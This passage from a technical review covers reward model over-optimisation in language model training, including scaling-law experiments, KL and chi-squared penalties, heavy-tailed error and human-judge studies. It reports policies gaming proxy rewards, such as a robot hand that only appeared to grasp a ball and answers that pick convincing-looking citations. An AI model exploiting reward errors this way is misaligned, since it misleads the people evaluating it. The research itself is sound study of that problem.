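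Similar results hold for training. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, contrast two kinds of guarantee. Without pessimism, a guarantee typically depends on how well the data covers every policy that training might produce, including bad ones that the reward model overrates. With a chi-squared penalty, it depends only on coverage of the better policy. A KL penalty can fail to give this second kind of guarantee, whatever its strength. Their method modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, by replacing ln(q/p) with q/p + ln(q/p).

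Good coverage at the start of training doesn't ensure good coverage later, even with a perfect reward model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a case in which the reference policy gives the best response with probability at least 1/6. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, then drives the probability of that response almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising, and needs exponentially many steps to recover. Repeatedly replacing the reference policy in the KL penalty with the latest policy prevents this. But their analysis assumes an exact reward. With a learned reward, each replacement also lets the policy move further from the responses on which the reward model was accurate.

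### Regret bounds for soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n relies less on the single highest score than ordinary best-of-n does. Aminian and colleagues bound its regret using a measure of error between the average and the worst case. They first convert both rewards to ranks under the reference policy, so that a mere difference of scale doesn't count as an error. They then define the tilted error as

λ·ln E_p[exp((r − r*)²/λ)],

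where λ is the softness of the selection. For large λ this is close to the mean squared error, and as λ approaches zero it approaches the largest squared error. Suppose the error is 0.02 on nearly all responses and 0.5 on one in a million. The square root of the tilted error is 0.03 at λ = 0.025, 0.33 at λ = 0.01, and 0.5 in the limit.

Let C* be 1 divided by the reference policy's probability of giving a truly best response, and let C_r be the same for the responses that the proxy rates highest. When n is very large, their limit on regret is

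√(tilted error) · (√C_r + √C*) + λ·ln C*.

For ordinary best-of-n, the last term disappears and the largest error replaces the tilted error. Soft best-of-n therefore has the tighter guarantee if it reduces the error part by more than λ·ln C*. In the example, with C_r = C* = 25 and λ = 0.025, the limit is 0.39 for soft best-of-n and 5 for ordinary best-of-n. The limit of 5 gives no guarantee because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

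The improvement depends on the badly overrated response not having the highest proxy score. If it does, C_r is a million, the error is multiplied by at least 1,000, and neither limit is useful. Yet softer selection should help most in this case, because ordinary best-of-n with enough draws would always return that response.

Aminian and colleagues also derive lower bounds on regret. The bound for ordinary best-of-n multiplies the chance that none of the n draws is a best response by the gap in golden reward between the best and second-best responses, then subtracts n times the largest error, capped at 1. If the reference policy gives a best response 4% of the time, 16 draws miss it 52% of the time. But in the example above, where the largest error is 0.5, the subtracted amount reaches 1 at n = 2, so the bound is not positive for any n of 2 or more.

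### Heavy-tailed error

The chi-squared bound requires only that the error has a finite standard deviation. A KL penalty gives no such bound if very large errors are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

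The main construction shifts a small amount of probability to responses with very large errors. Suppose the original policy produces an error above t with probability 1/t³ for t ≥ 1, and a new policy raises that probability to 1/t. These responses then add at least 1 to the average proxy reward, however large t is. The new policy's KL divergence from the original is roughly (1/t)·ln((1/t)/(1/t³)), or 2·ln(t)/t, which goes to zero as t grows.

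| t | New probability of an error above t | KL divergence, power-law error | χ², power-law error | KL divergence, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 9.8 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 1,000 | 500 |

With normal error (standard deviation 1), the same manoeuvre requires a larger KL divergence as t grows, because responses with such errors are so rare under the reference policy. With the power law, the required divergence approaches zero, and a policy could even add 100 to the average proxy reward this way. If the golden reward is light-tailed, its average barely changes. By the square-root bound with σ = 1, a policy at 0.013 nats can't have a golden gain above 0.16. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for an arbitrarily large proxy gain with no golden gain.

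The chi-squared column moves in the opposite direction from the KL column. This power law has a finite standard deviation of 0.87, so limiting χ² still limits the gap, and a chi-squared penalty would rule out these policies. The chi-squared bound would also fail if the tails were heavy enough to make the standard deviation infinite.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that under an ordinary KL penalty both the proxy reward and the KL divergence would grow, which would allow the golden reward to grow too. They consider catastrophic Goodhart more plausible when developers cap the KL divergence at a fixed value. Training can then raise the proxy reward further by making a few responses more extreme and the rest worse. An upper limit on the reward prevents the problem in principle. Real models' rewards always have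 such a limit, but it may be too high to matter in practice.

Results are much better when the error is light-tailed and independent of the golden reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the golden reward is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, its average under the ideal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. This follows from the cancellation described earlier for independent noise, which requires the average of exp(e/λ) to be finite. That average is finite at every λ for a normal error, but infinite at every λ for a heavy-tailed one.

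They find the same division when one keeps only responses that score above a threshold, which resembles best-of-n. Suppose a response's golden reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the error is independent of it. With normal error, responses that score above 3 have an average golden reward of 0.997, and a higher threshold brings the average closer to 1. With the power-law error, the average is 0.78 for a threshold of 3, 0.29 for 10 and 0.03 for 100. Nearly every response that passes a high threshold under the power law does so because of a huge error, and good and bad responses are about equally likely to have one. So independent error can produce over-optimisation if its tail is heavy enough.

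The independence assumption is doubtful for real reward models, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. Errors that favour long or confident answers are unlikely to be independent of quality. In Gans's example, every error is smaller than 0.3 in magnitude, so the errors have no heavy tails, but strong optimisation still makes the answers worse.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two public reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model built on Pythia. They had no golden reward, so they could measure only the proxy reward. If the proxy reward is light-tailed, its error usually is too, although a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed true reward could in theory cancel.

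The researchers scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the tail was heavy in the strict sense. They give more weight to the Llama texts, because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

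Sampling can't reveal one-in-a-billion responses, so they also searched for high-scoring strings directly, adjusting tokens step by step to raise Starling's score. The best string scored about 2.2, but Llama would produce it with a probability of only about e^(−1340). A policy that gave this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Best-of-n reaches the same divergence at about 1.7 million draws and would gain far more reward. For this reward model, then, there did not seem to be a way to get an enormous proxy reward with a small KL divergence, at least among strings that the search could find.

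The evidence covers only two reward models, and the Llama texts began with five random tokens instead of a user's question. It suggests that heavy tails are not the usual cause of over-optimisation in models like these. Kwa and colleagues warn that future reward sources could differ, because heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world. A reward based on money earned or page views, for example, would have a much heavier tail than the output of a reward model trained on comparisons.

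## Experiments in which a reward model plays the judge

The bounds above limit the golden gain but don't determine where it peaks for a real language model. Finding the peak requires measuring the golden reward at many levels of optimisation, and people would have to judge thousands of responses at each level. To avoid this expense, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large reward model. This gold reward model can score any response cheaply and always gives the same response the same score.

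### The original experiment

The gold reward model has 6 billion parameters and comes from the work on InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. Gao and colleagues had a language model write pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. This gave them 100,000 comparisons. They kept 10% for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. They scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gain of 1 in gold score is one standard deviation.

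One of the prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on a single prompt fluctuate as n grows. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

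### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plot scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the reference policy. This is a natural scale, because the square-root bound on the gain in any reward is a straight line in d. The golden gains fit two different curves:

best-of-n: d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. In both curves, α determines how fast the golden gain grows at first, and β determines how soon it starts to fall.

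Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β − β·log d for reinforcement learning. Solving for d and substituting the result back into each curve gives the height of its peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Golden gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·exp(α/β − 1) |
| Golden gain back to zero at d = | α/β | exp(α/β) |

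(A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that is the value of d at the peak.)

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The golden gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws. It returns to zero at four times that divergence, 16 nats, which would take about 24 million draws. The decline is slower for reinforcement learning, where the gain returns to zero at e², or about 7.4, times the divergence of the peak.

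The best-of-n curve fit the existing data and also predicted new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit alone. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They chose the reinforcement learning curve after seeing all the data, although it also extrapolated well when fitted only to the early part of each run.

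The reinforcement learning curve can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and a golden reward with σ = 1, it exceeds the square-root bound at every divergence below about 0.19 nats. Gao and colleagues note the problem at the origin and tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope there finite, but the new curve extrapolated much worse.

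The curves also can't hold indefinitely in the other direction, because both fall without limit, whereas a language model with a maximum response length has a worst possible response. They summarize the range that the experiments covered.

The best-of-n curve has the same form as Mroueh's theoretical bound for KL-penalised training when the two divergences in that bound are set equal. The bound then becomes d·(√2·σ − δ·d), which is the best-of-n curve with α = √2·σ and β = δ. The corresponding bound for best-of-n has no term that makes it fall, so it doesn't predict a decline. The resemblance is weak support for the theory because the falling term in the training bound was an assumption.

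Because the proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between its slope and α as the part of the gain lost to ordinary noise (regressional Goodhart). They attribute most of the β term to responses unlike the proxy's training data (extremal Goodhart). The Gaussian example fits their explanation of the slope difference. Under the ideal KL-penalised policy, its proxy gain is exactly 2d and its golden gain is exactly d, so α is 1 and β is 0. Their explanation of β is a conjecture, because the experiment didn't measure how unfamiliar the responses were, and noise with a heavy enough tail could also make the golden reward fall.

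### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxies gave higher golden gains and later peaks. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, and only β fell as the proxies grew. Small changes in β matter a lot because the peak's position depends exponentially on β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the golden gain at the peak from 1.36 to 1.79.

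More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, and optimising them gained almost nothing. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. On held-out comparisons, where guessing gives a loss of 0.693, the average loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000. Above the threshold, the golden gain rose with more data, but α and β showed no clean trend, unlike when proxy size varied.

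Gao and colleagues also asked whether two proxies with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation, even if one is a large model trained on little data and the other a small model trained on a lot. Their results at n = 1,000 were weak evidence that they are.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion one and gained less. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, although one might expect a larger policy to be better at finding a proxy's mistakes. With only two policy sizes, this comparison shows little about much larger models.

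The two optimisation methods are hard to compare by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n to reach the same scores, both as scores rose and as they later fell. A divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be too large, or needlessly small, for the other. The methods look much more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy score, although reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two scores and then reaches a higher peak gold score than best-of-n.

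### The KL penalty as early stopping

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given KL divergence. A run with a strong penalty followed the same curve of gold score against divergence as a run without one, but stopped at a lower divergence. Ending the unpenalised run at that divergence would have given equally good answers.

The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence. This agrees with the derivation of the ideal policy, which has the highest proxy reward for its divergence. But the gold score stayed the same, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores, and the researchers turned the penalty off in all their other reinforcement learning runs.

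Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO itself also limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the policy. This slows the growth in divergence from the reference policy even with no explicit penalty, and they don't know why this limit seems to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty does.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

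Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit, so one might hope that it avoids over-optimisation. It relies on the fact that the ideal KL-penalised policy determines the reward, apart from a term in Z that cancels in the difference between two responses to the same prompt:

r₁ − r₂ = λ·ln(q(y₁)/p(y₁)) − λ·ln(q(y₂)/p(y₂)).

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on the policy, so a developer can train the policy directly on human comparisons. Two related methods use the same difference in another loss. IPO penalises the squared gap between the difference and a fixed margin, and SLiC stops penalising a pair once the difference exceeds a margin.

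Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three direct alignment algorithms. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of λ, which controls the strength of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with the dataset's summaries on 256 held-out posts. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell for every method. The runs with the weakest constraint often performed best after training on a quarter of the data.

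The 1-billion-parameter model did worst. It moved furthest from its reference policy and over-optimised almost at once. IPO was the most resistant method and showed little or no decline with the largest model. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not remove the decline. The researchers found the same pattern for DPO and SLiC with a Gemma model on a different dataset. A win rate from 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring settings mean little, but the overall pattern recurs often enough to be convincing.

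Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fits these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n curve, fits about as well, so the results don't show which of the two forms is right for direct alignment.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little the loss constrains the policy. Suppose annotators compare responses A and B twice and disagree, nobody compares C, and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. The loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives A and B equal probability, so it is the same if they get 50% each or if they get 0.5% each and C gets the remaining 99%. An ordinary reward model may also give C an arbitrary score, but here the arbitrary value directly affects the policy. In a toy experiment with a small neural network and a single comparison, all three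 methods moved a substantial share of probability to sequences outside the data.

Unlike the original study, this one used GPT-4 to judge the results. People labelled the training comparisons, so part of the decline could reflect differences between their preferences and GPT-4's.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, also used a gold reward model, but with newer models. They trained the policy with a form of DPO in which it keeps generating new pairs of stories and a proxy picks the better story in each pair. Both the gold model and the proxies are language models that compare two stories and pick a winner. The gold model has 32 billion parameters, and the proxies have 0.6 to 14 billion. The researchers converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

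In one run, the policy and the proxy each had 4 billion parameters. Between training steps 320 and 460, the policy's proxy rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. By the Elo formula, the gold judge would choose a story from step 320 over one from step 460 about 85% of the time. Many other runs were still improving near the end.

Larger proxies helped here too, even when they were larger than the policy. In a fit to 16 runs, each doubling of the proxy's size was associated with an extra 116 to 136 Elo points, enough to win about two comparisons in three. Policy size had a less consistent effect than in the original experiment. With proxies that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320. Since these are training steps and not KL divergences, the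 larger policy may simply have moved away from its starting point faster.

Weaker regularisation gave better stories. Over the first 250 steps, the peak gold rating was 357 in the strictest setting (λ = 0.1) and 1,122 in the loosest (λ = 0.002). This is consistent with viewing the KL penalty as early stopping, because the strictest runs barely left the reference policy and the loosest had apparently not yet reached the point where the gold rating falls.

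### A scaling law for the amount of data

Gao and colleagues left open how the golden gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they argue, the best achievable golden gain grows as

√min(log M, K).

When K is small, optimisation limits the gain, which grows as √K, as in the square-root bound. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the comparisons contain too little information to support any further gain.

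They derive this from a simple model. Each response in a large universe of possible responses has a golden reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response is independently suitable with probability p. Someone picks M pairs of responses without knowing their rewards, and an annotator reports which response in each pair is better. A policy then takes a prompt and the labels as input and chooses a suitable response. The reference policy chooses without using the labels.

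The theorem states that for any such policy, however it uses the data,

golden gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

In the first half of the proof, the limit involving K is the square-root bound again. For the other half, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which at most 2pM on average suit a given prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The golden gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, where Z is the highest reward, relative to the mean, among the suitable responses in the data, or zero if none is above the mean.

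To bound the average of Z, take any positive t. The exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, and each normal reward contributes exp(t²σ²/2) on average, so

E[exp(t·Z)] ≤ 1 + 2pM·exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2).

Because the exponential function is convex, exp(t·E[Z]) is at most E[exp(t·Z)]. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This is the expression from the proof of the square-root bound, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of the KL divergence. The best choice of t gives σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)). Label noise doesn't affect the argument, because noisy labels also carry no information about responses outside the data.

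Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can nearly reach the limit if every pair among about √(2M) responses is compared once, instead of spreading the comparisons over 2M responses. This uses at most M comparisons and gives the full ranking of those responses, so the policy can choose the best suitable one. The gain is close to σ·√(2·log(p√M)) when both K and the amount of data are large. Since log √M is half of log M, this falls short of the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2. With noisy labels, ranking the responses by their share of wins works almost as well once there are enough of them.

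This theory predicts that the golden gain levels off rather than falls. Aouad and colleagues suggest setting the KL budget near log(pM), arguing that a larger one risks over-optimisation, but the theorem doesn't imply that the gain declines beyond that point. Their proxy is the posterior mean of each reward given the labels. A correct posterior mean stays unbiased after selection, so a larger budget can't reduce the gain. The gain can decline only if the reward model differs from the posterior mean, as fitted reward models do.

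### Testing the data law

Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a 70-billion-parameter model, as the gold reward model. They drew 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each prompt, which they paired into 300 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on datasets ranging from 600 comparisons (two prompts) to 300,000 (all 1,000 prompts).

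The test set had 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every proxy, the researchers computed the average gold score of best-of-n at many values of n and recorded the highest. They also tried the ideal KL-penalised policy, which they approximated by reweighting the same responses. In each setting they used ten dataset sizes and fitted a + b·f(M) to the peak gain, for four choices of f.

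With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy and best-of-n, √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak gain and log M explained 99.0%, where M is the amount of data. √M explained only 80.3% and M only 57.1%. The golden gain therefore grows much more slowly than any ordinary power of M. Whether it grows as log M or √log M is less certain. The next table gives the share of variance explained for the KL-penalised policy. Labels are either exact or drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, and the random draws changed 33.6% of them.

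| Proxy | Labels | Fit of √log M | Fit of log M | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 1.00 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.71 |
| 1.7B | Exact | 0.989 | Lower | Below 0.05 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 1.00 |
| 4B | Exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.002 |

For the smallest proxy, the data can't distinguish the two forms, and with noisy labels log M fits very slightly better. √log M fits better only for the two larger proxies with exact labels. The forms are hard to tell apart partly because of the range tested. As M goes from 600 to 300,000, √log M rises from 2.53 to 3.55, and it never departs from a straight line in log M by more than about 4% of that rise.

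The good fit supports the form of the law more than the mechanism behind it. In the model, the labels give no information about responses outside the data, so a policy choosing only among new responses would gain nothing. But every response in the test was new, so the gain came entirely from the proxies' ability to generalise, which the model represents only through the single number p. The law also fitted even though the gold scores on individual prompts weren't normally distributed.

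The experiment also varied more than the amount of data. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, so the larger datasets were more diverse. They also allowed more updates of the proxy. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest 500. Gao and colleagues found that repeated passes barely helped, which suggests that the improvement came mostly from the new data rather than the extra updates, but only a similar check here could establish that.

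### What ten times more data buys

Aouad and colleagues don't report the fitted values of a and b, but the share of the improvement that comes from each tenfold increase in comparisons doesn't depend on them. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M rises by 1.02. The last tenfold increase, from 30,000 to 300,000, contributes 0.34, or a third of that rise. Another tenfold increase, to 3 million, would add 0.31, so a developer would gain about 30% of the improvement already achieved between 600 and 300,000.

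If the true form is log M, the figure is 37%, so the choice between the two forms hardly matters for this decision. The difference between them grows slowly. With a thousand times as much data as the largest dataset, the further improvement would be 85% of the original under √log M and 111% under log M.

These figures compare one improvement with another, not with the total golden gain, which also depends on a. In the theoretical limit, the effect on the total depends on p. Going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons raises the limit by 8% if every response suits every prompt (p = 1), and by 17% if only one response in a thousand is suitable.

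More data also allows more optimisation. Multiplying the number of comparisons, M, by ten raises log(pM) by log 10, or 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, the divergence is close to log n − 1, so n can increase in proportion to M. This rule is hard to apply exactly because developers can't measure p. It is also unclear whether the experiment reached the limit set by data, if the theory is taken literally. Best-of-8,192 has a divergence of 8.0 nats, which exceeds log(1 + 2pM) with 300,000 comparisons only if p is under about 0.5%.

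The law also assumes that the developer stops at the best n for each proxy. The researchers used the gold score to find that n, and a developer who has only the proxy score would usually do worse.

### Human error and shared error

The proxy's overestimate of a gain in human judgement has two parts:

proxy gain − human gain = (proxy gain − gold gain) + (gold gain − human gain).

All experiments with a gold reward model measure only the first part. The second part can be large, and it doesn't necessarily peak or level off where the first does.

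In the riddle from the original experiment, for example, the response with the highest proxy score at n = 30,000 was an answer about potholes that damage passing vehicles. Its gold score was 0.55, above the 0.48 for "A sponge". By the gold score, optimisation had improved the answer, although most people would say it had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold reward model trained on the same feedback could share that error.

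Human judgements are also less consistent than gold scores, and this can change the result. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes a system that simulates annotators with language models. Training on human labels led to over-optimisation, as did training on labels from simulated annotators with varied preferences and added noise. Training on plain GPT-4 labels did not, so a developer relying on them would have concluded that optimisation could safely continue for much longer. Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation even with perfectly consistent labels, so noise isn't necessary for it, but an experiment without noise may place the peak too late.

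Errors that the proxy shares with the gold reward model are harder to detect than noise. The proxy is trained on the gold model's labels, so if the gold model overrates confident answers, a proxy that fits those labels perfectly will too. Choosing a gold model from a different family, as Aouad and colleagues did, doesn't prevent this. In the Gaussian example, a second reward model that shared half of the first one's error variance revealed only half of the overestimate. A gold model likewise misses the part of the overestimate that comes from errors the proxy learned from it.

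In Raychev and colleagues' study, the policies, proxies and gold judge all come from the Qwen3 family, and some results suggest that the gold ratings were an incomplete measure of quality. At the peak of one highly rated run, 94% of the stories began with the same line. The study also compared policies trained with proxies that gave a verdict directly and policies trained with proxies that reasoned first. In two settings, the gold ratings imply that stories from policies trained with the direct proxies should win about 69% and 82% of comparisons. A larger Qwen3 model, acting as a second judge, chose them in 17 of 40 comparisons (43%) and 25 of 40 (63%). Part of the drop may be the optimizer's curse, because the researchers had selected each run's best point by its gold rating. The second judge also used different criteria and, as another Qwen3 model, could share errors with the first.

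## Evidence from human judges and deployed assistants

Experiments with human judges measure a proxy's whole overestimate, including the part that a gold reward model misses, but they are expensive and so usually test only a few levels of optimisation. Companies that run chatbots can test on millions of messages, but they mostly record users' reactions, which may differ from careful judgement.

### Human preference as optimisation increases

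Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fitted reward models to people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Their full dataset has 64,832 comparisons. To find out how far they could optimise, they trained policies with PPO against an early reward model, using different KL penalty strengths. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with the posters' own. The reward model's scores are log-odds, so one can convert them to predicted win rates and compare these directly with the labelers' choices.

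Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labelers' preference fell behind the reward model's prediction and then declined, until higher predicted preference went with lower actual preference. This is over-optimisation in the strict sense. One of the policies had moved 250 nats from the reference policy, a distance that best-of-n sampling would need roughly 10¹⁰⁹ draws to match. The experiment used one early reward model and one task, so it is better evidence that human preference rises and then falls than for where the peak lies in general.

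With less extreme optimisation, the gain was large. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger trained only on example summaries. Some of the gain came from length. Controlling for it lowered the win rates of the policies trained on feedback by about 5 points, to around 65% for the 6.7-billion-parameter one. The reward model also gave more weight to length than people did. When someone had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

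Stiennon and colleagues also ran best-of-n with ROUGE, a standard formula that scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary. Human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward models. ROUGE matched labelers' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the models trained on examples, but in only about 50%, no better than guessing, when the summaries came from a policy trained on feedback. On those better summaries, the learned reward models still matched labelers' preferences 62% of the time.

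*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) studied much weaker optimisation. The researchers trained GPT-3 models to answer questions by searching the web and citing pages, first by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. They then trained reward models on about 16,000 comparisons of answers. In best-of-64 sampling, the model writes 64 answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With the largest model, people preferred these answers to single answers from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time, a gain of 0.75 in log-odds. When the researchers trained the policy with PPO on the same reward, people preferred its answers 58% of the time, a gain of 0.32.

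A second reward model, fitted to a separate part of the data, predicted the human preference for best-of-n answers well, which suggests the two models shared little error. Best-of-64 moves the policy by at most 3.2 nats, far less than the 250 nats in the summarisation experiment. Nakano and colleagues trusted the second model only for policies that had not been trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model.

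Over-optimisation is one of several possible reasons why PPO did worse. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from the imitation policy and from best-of-n, which may have made it less reliable on PPO's answers. Best-of-64 could also visit many more websites and choose an answer based on what each attempt had found. The PPO gain also depended on the starting point, since careful tuning of the imitation policy removed much of PPO's original advantage.

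Human judges also make errors. Nakano and colleagues found that labelers struggled to spot subtle fabrications, and they warn that judging answers by their citations encourages a model to pick sources that look convincing. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions based on common misconceptions, their best model's answers were true 75% of the time, but both true and informative 54% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarisation project in which labelers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. In response, Stiennon and colleagues trained their own labelers closely and gave them regular feedback. These labelers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Even a golden reward supplied by people depends on who those people are and how the researchers instruct them.

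### Checking one reward model with another

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used a cheaper check to follow the gap throughout training. They split their comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They then used PPO to train policies of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on the first model's score, and measured the results with the second. One set of runs trained every policy on the score of a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and another trained each policy on the score of a reward model its own size.

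The two reward models initially agreed closely, but after about 150,000 training samples the first began to give a higher average score than the second. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter model. Bai and colleagues caution that the two models may share errors, so the gap between their scores probably understates the gap between the proxy and human judgement.

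They also found that, for much of training, the proxy gain rose roughly in a straight line with the square root of the KL divergence. Their explanation is that a small change to the policy has a first-order effect on the average reward but only a second-order effect on the KL divergence. To see this, write the new policy as

q(y) = p(y) · (1 + ε·h(y)),

where ε is small and h averages zero under the reference policy p. The gain in any reward r is ε·Cov(h, r), and the KL divergence is approximately ε²·Var(h)/2. Eliminating ε gives

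gain ≈ corr(h, r) · SD(r) · √(2·KL).

For a normally distributed reward, this is the square-root bound multiplied by a correlation that can't exceed 1. Bai and colleagues had guessed that the straight line might be an upper limit on the reward. The bound confirms a version of that guess for sub-Gaussian rewards.

The same approximation applies to the golden reward, with a different correlation. As long as the policy keeps moving in the same direction h, the golden gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain, so both keep rising. Bai and colleagues take the straight line as a sign that most of their training stayed in this range of small changes. But the line alone doesn't establish this, because in experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy score followed a similar line even after the gold score had started to fall.

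The KL penalty can't have restrained these runs much. Its strength was 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 points of reward. A difference of 0.1 points corresponds to a predicted win rate of 52.5%.

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots of a policy from different stages of training. The policy improved a lot, but the crowdworkers' ratings did not match the reward model's predictions. After further analysis, they attributed a significant part of the mismatch to responses that differed from the reward model's training data. This finding supports a similar explanation that Gao and colleagues later conjectured for the falling gold score.

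A reward model fitted to all of the project's data was also less accurate on better responses. It matched crowdworkers' choices on 74% of held-out comparisons between responses from the early models, 70% for responses chosen by best-of-n, and 67% for responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning. To test whether the source of the comparisons affects the final policy, Bai and colleagues trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the early models, and another using the same number drawn equally from all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The two datasets were the same size, so the advantage must come from which responses people compared.

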